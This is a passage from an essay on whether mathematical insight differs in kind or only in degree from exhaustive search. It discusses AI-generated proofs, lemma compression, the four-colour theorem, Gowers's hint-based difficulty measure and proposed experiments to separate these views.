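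Mark Steiner's *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) gives a different criterion. An explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and a reader can see how the result would change if that property changed. The factoring proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* meets this criterion better than the proof that checks remainders, because it extends directly to the product of four consecutive numbers.

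Both criteria work well on small examples and less well on mixed proofs. In its proof about five points on a sphere, AlphaProof finds the right plane and then checks six cases. Calling some of the steps explanatory seems more accurate than classifying the whole proof.

The distinction became a matter of public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours, as a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean.

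De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, responded by separating two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An *intelligible* proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and build on. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both. They point out that an argument that conveys a grand idea without establishing the result is just as serious a failure as a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

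The same proof can meet both standards, so the distinction does not by itself put search and insight in separate categories. Intelligibility also depends on effort. Gamburd distinguishes a proof that nobody has read from one that nobody could read, and presumes that people can read the 166 pages.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that AI companies now pursue solutions without the insight.

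Other mathematicians disputed parts of this:

- Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, replied that mathematicians lie on a spectrum. Some seek understanding in order to solve problems, and others solve problems in order to understand. He did not want to call either attitude wrong.
- Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), argued that standards of understanding change. The classification of finite simple groups already exceeds what any one mathematician can absorb.

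The declaration concerns the purpose of mathematics, and one can agree with it while believing that insight is only efficient search. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong questions. Even someone interested only in answers could accept this as a reason to care about understanding. If Cohn is right, an explanation should have observable effects on later work.

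### Insight as compression

In the keypad example, one calculation replaces 16 divisions. Someone who thinks exhaustive search and insight differ only in degree would say that every insight does this on a larger scale.

Asvin G. describes a bigger case, trying to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed. A search has to rule out every arrangement on the remaining 62 squares. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so the covering is impossible. This argument would be just as short for an 80 × 80 board, where the search would be vastly longer.

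Proof theory shows how much lemmas can shorten a proof. Gentzen's method can remove these intermediate claims, or cuts. As a simplified example, suppose a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for *x* it also holds for *x* + 1. Proving that it holds for 1,024 without any lemma takes 1,024 applications of the rule.

With lemmas, one first applies the rule twice to show that the property passes from any *x* to *x* + 2. Applying that lemma twice shows that the property passes from *x* to *x* + 4. Each new lemma doubles the distance, so the tenth reaches *x* + 1,024 after about 20 steps in all.

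A more abstract lemma shortens the proof far more. Call *n* *reachable* if the property passes from every *x* to *x* + 2ⁿ. Taking that step twice adds 2ⁿ⁺¹, so reachability, like the original property, passes from each number to the next. The same ten lemmas, now about reachability, therefore show that 1,024 is reachable. The original property then holds for 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Without lemmas, the proof would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. Lemmas about a still more abstract property would add another exponent.

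In *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984), the logician George Boolos gave a valid inference that can be proved in a few pages using lemmas. Aryal recounts that the proof without lemmas would not fit in the physical universe. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov had already proved that removing lemmas can make a proof longer than any fixed tower of exponentials in its original size. A tower of 2s, for example, grows from 2 to 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next value has 19,729 digits.

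Boolos concluded that proofs can do without lemmas only in principle. Aryal found proofs in mathlib that support this on a smaller scale. They contain hundreds of nested claims and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as long without them.

Still, not every lemma is an insight. Once someone has thought of doubling, the hundredth doubling lemma is routine. Most of the claims inside mathlib's proofs save no space. Aryal's program measures the gigantic proofs without writing them out, by storing each distinct piece once and counting the copies. This is a very powerful form of compression, but it requires no understanding of the mathematics.

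A short proof can also fail to explain anything. Gamburd cites mathematician Akshay Venkatesh's example of a 30-line machine proof about a one-axiom definition of a group (a basic structure in algebra). A reader can't follow any two consecutive lines of it. An instruction such as "try every colouring" is very short, however long it takes to carry out.

Asvin G. makes a related criticism, that measures of compression overlook the new questions a concept opens up. Leonhard Euler introduced what we now call graphs, points joined by lines, to settle a puzzle about bridges, and later mathematicians used them to study networks and surfaces. A defender of the compression view could answer by measuring how much a concept shortens all the later proofs that use it. That seems a better measure, but nobody can calculate it from one proof.

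### The four-colour theorem

Rota's example contains both an idea and a search. If exactly three regions meet at every corner of a map, and each region's score is 6 minus its number of neighbours, then Euler's formula implies that the scores add up to 12. For instance, the surface of a cube is a map of six faces with four neighbours each, so each face scores 2 and the total is 12. Some region must therefore have a positive score, which means it has at most five neighbours.

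In outline, this proves that six colours are enough. Remove a region with at most five neighbours, colour the smaller map with six colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours use at most five colours, so one is free. On the surface of a doughnut the scores add up to 0, so some region has at most six neighbours. The same argument shows that seven colours are enough, and some maps on a doughnut need seven.

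Getting from six colours down to four on an ordinary map is much harder. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did it by moving the scores between regions according to fixed rules, a technique called *discharging*. The total stays at 12, so some region still ends up with a positive score. They showed that a positive score can occur only near one of a finite list of configurations. They also showed that a smallest map needing five colours can't contain any configuration on the list, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would then extend to the whole map. Such a map would have to contain one, so no map needs five colours.

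Checking the configurations took over a thousand hours of computer time. Asvin G. counts 1,482 of them and Gamburd nearly two thousand. The counts probably differ because Appel and Haken later shortened their list. Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 in 1997, but mathematicians remained dissatisfied.

Rota's complaint fits the list of configurations better than the whole proof. The scoring argument explains why five neighbours matter and carries over to the doughnut, while the list applies only to the original problem. Haken himself separated the two parts. Gamburd quotes him as saying that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Still, there would have been no finite list to check without an idea.

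Asvin G. mentions a similar proof in number theory, Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than five is the sum of three primes. The proof combines a general method for large numbers with a computer check of every case below about 10²⁷.

### Ideas for slow calculators

Asvin G. concludes from the four-colour theorem that how satisfying a proof is depends partly on how many cases remain to be checked, and that the acceptable number is subjective. He writes that "Human mathematics is concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak." People can hold only a few things in mind and lose track of long chains of reasoning, so they develop concepts until the remaining search is short.

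Macbeth's readable Lean proofs offer some evidence that easier calculation can change which proof a person finds clearest. With a computer to do the checking, an expert writing for human readers chose to test 45 values where someone working on paper would probably have factored.

But some searches are too large even for machines. Asvin G. notes that a proof of ten steps with 100 choices at each has 100¹⁰ possible paths. A machine that tried a billion paths a second would take about 3,000 years to try them all, and ten thousand such machines would take about four months. With 20 steps, those ten thousand machines would take more than two billion times the age of the universe. A faster reasoner can therefore use search in place of some ideas, but it soon needs others as proofs get longer.

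Training can narrow a search by teaching the prover to prefer some tactics. If it considers only six at each step, as AlphaProof does in one round of sampling, ten steps leave about 60 million paths. Asvin G. calls such learned preferences *implicit concepts*, because they guide a search without giving the solver anything it could state. He contrasts them with *explicit concepts*, such as the colouring of the chessboard, which let the solver make a new kind of calculation. On this account, much of what a reasoning model has learned could replace human insight without appearing in its proofs.

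Asvin G. also argues that some problems are impossible to solve without a new explicit concept. His main example is the seven bridges of Königsberg, which asks for a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once. Euler observed that a walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass, except where the walk starts and ends, needs an even number of bridges. All four landmasses in Königsberg have an odd number, so no such walk exists.

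The Königsberg bridge problem could have been solved by trying every route. The seven bridges can be crossed in 5,040 orders, and the first can be crossed in either direction, so there are at most 10,080 routes, few enough for a patient person to check by hand. But that search would have settled the question only for Königsberg, whereas Euler's argument applies to every city.

The relative view is right that a faster reasoner can accept more cases, but no reasoner is fast enough to check all cities one by one, because there are infinitely many possible arrangements of bridges. A proof about all of them needs a general argument, though that argument may be modest, like the observation that every whole number leaves one of six remainders when divided by 6.

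Asvin G. wrote that AI systems could not yet create a new concept while working on a single problem. The unfamiliar code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that they now can. If so, inventing a concept was useful even for a system with far more computing power than any person.

### The price of an idea in bits

Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure search and insight on one scale in his contribution to the unit distance remarks by Alon and colleagues. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Gowers similarly defines a proof's difficulty as the number of bits in the shortest hint from which an expert could reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts" and credits discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri.

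An expert without a hint can always try every possible one. A 10-bit hint is one of 2¹⁰ possible strings, so this takes at most 1,024 attempts. Gowers therefore suggests measuring the work as roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hint and *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from it. As he acknowledges, this leaves out the time spent exploring wrong hints. The table includes that time, assuming that every attempt takes eight hours and work continues without breaks.

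| Length of hint | Attempts at most | One solver | Ten thousand solvers in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 341 days | 8 hours |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 960 years | 35 days |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | about 1 billion years | about 100,000 years |

On this scale, exhaustive search and insight differ only in degree, since enough attempts can replace any hint. But the number of attempts needed doubles with each bit of the hint, so in practice a long hint is irreplaceable. The scale also depends on the solver, because an expert who already knows a technique doesn't need a hint to use it. A model trained on many fields may need fewer bits than a specialist when the missing idea comes from another field.

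Gowers tried the measure on the unit distance problem. His first hint was to look for a counterexample, a choice between two options that would normally count as one bit. He would count it as more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. An expert who gave a counterexample a 1 in 16 chance would gain four bits from the hint, since 2⁴ = 16. Another hint, which Will Sawin suggested, was to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the whole sequence of hints would be fairly short. He expected a much longer one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances, although he called all of this wild speculation.

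A long hint need not contain an insight, however. Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four others. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

```
27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵
```

The four numbers on the left fit into 8 bits each, so a 32-bit hint settles the conjecture. That is a substantial hint by Gowers's measure, but a reader learns nothing about fifth powers from it. The measure captures only how hard a proof is to find.

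### How someone found the proof

A search can lead to an idea. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11 by calculating the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences of those are 6, 12 and 18, and the differences after that are all 6. He tried other powers and found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always ends in the constant *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*). He had no proof, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it. The unit distance proof also came after a broad search, according to Shankar's description of the chain of thought, but it rests on one central idea.

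The idea behind a theorem may also be missing from its proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once the definitions were right. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state, so counting the steps or lemmas in the proof would miss most of the achievement.

The length of a model's chain of thought is therefore poor evidence of whether its proof contains an insight. People or models may also have used insight to find a proof that ends with a large computer check.

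### Tests that could tell the views apart

Steiner's criterion suggests an experiment on transfer. One group of solvers reads a proof by cases, another reads a proof of the same theorem that seems explanatory, and a third is told only that the theorem is true. All three groups then attempt variants of the problem, chosen by someone who has seen neither proof. For the keypad problem, they might have to find which other digits give multiples of 37. The third group is necessary because knowing that a theorem is true can itself help with its variants.

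Researchers could test for reuse by removing a lemma from a proof, measuring how much work a prover needs to finish without it, and then counting how many later proofs on other topics cite it. A lemma that takes a lot of work to replace but is never reused may just be a long calculation. Citation counts within a single library are less informative because they also depend on how its contributors divide up their files.

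Gowers's measure could also be estimated by experiment. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts without a hint and once in two attempts with it. The hint makes success 1,000 times as likely, so it is worth about 10 bits. Models suit this experiment better than people do, because a researcher can start each attempt with no memory of the hint, which isn't possible with a person.

| Test | If the difference is one of kind | If it is one of degree | If it depends on the reasoner |
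|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to variants | Proofs by cases help no more than knowing the theorem is true | The benefit rises gradually as proofs cover more cases with each step | People and models benefit from different proofs |
| Reuse of lemmas | A few lemmas recur across subjects and the rest hardly at all | Reuse varies smoothly from lemma to lemma | People and models reuse different lemmas |
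| Hints against attempts | Some hints help in ways that extra attempts never match | Enough extra attempts can replace any hint | The same hint is worth different numbers of bits to different solvers |

The last row can't fully separate the first two views, because a billion extra attempts might help as much as a hint even if a million don't. Results on transfer would be easier to interpret, provided the proofs in each group were equally long and well written.

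Mathematicians have proposed harder tests for the models themselves. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) noted in August that language models both prove difficult statements and find counterexamples. According to Gamburd, Gowers also asked whether they could prove theorems by methods that are surprising at first but seem natural with hindsight. This comes close to what people mean by insight, but judgements about what is surprising or natural are easy to revise once the answer is known.

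Gamburd also describes Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", in which a prover must determine, without outside data or theory, whether the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about a sequence of whole numbers, is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that mathematicians built up over a long period. A success with an unreadable proof would be strong evidence that other reasoners can do without human concepts. We would learn less from a failure, since a person starting from nothing would probably fail too.

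The Riemann archive would be a good place to start testing lemmas. Deleting them from Alpöge's code one at a time, much as *SeVerus* does with proofs about programs, would show which ones a prover can easily replace. The lemmas it cannot replace, especially those with short proofs, would be good ones for a mathematician to read first.
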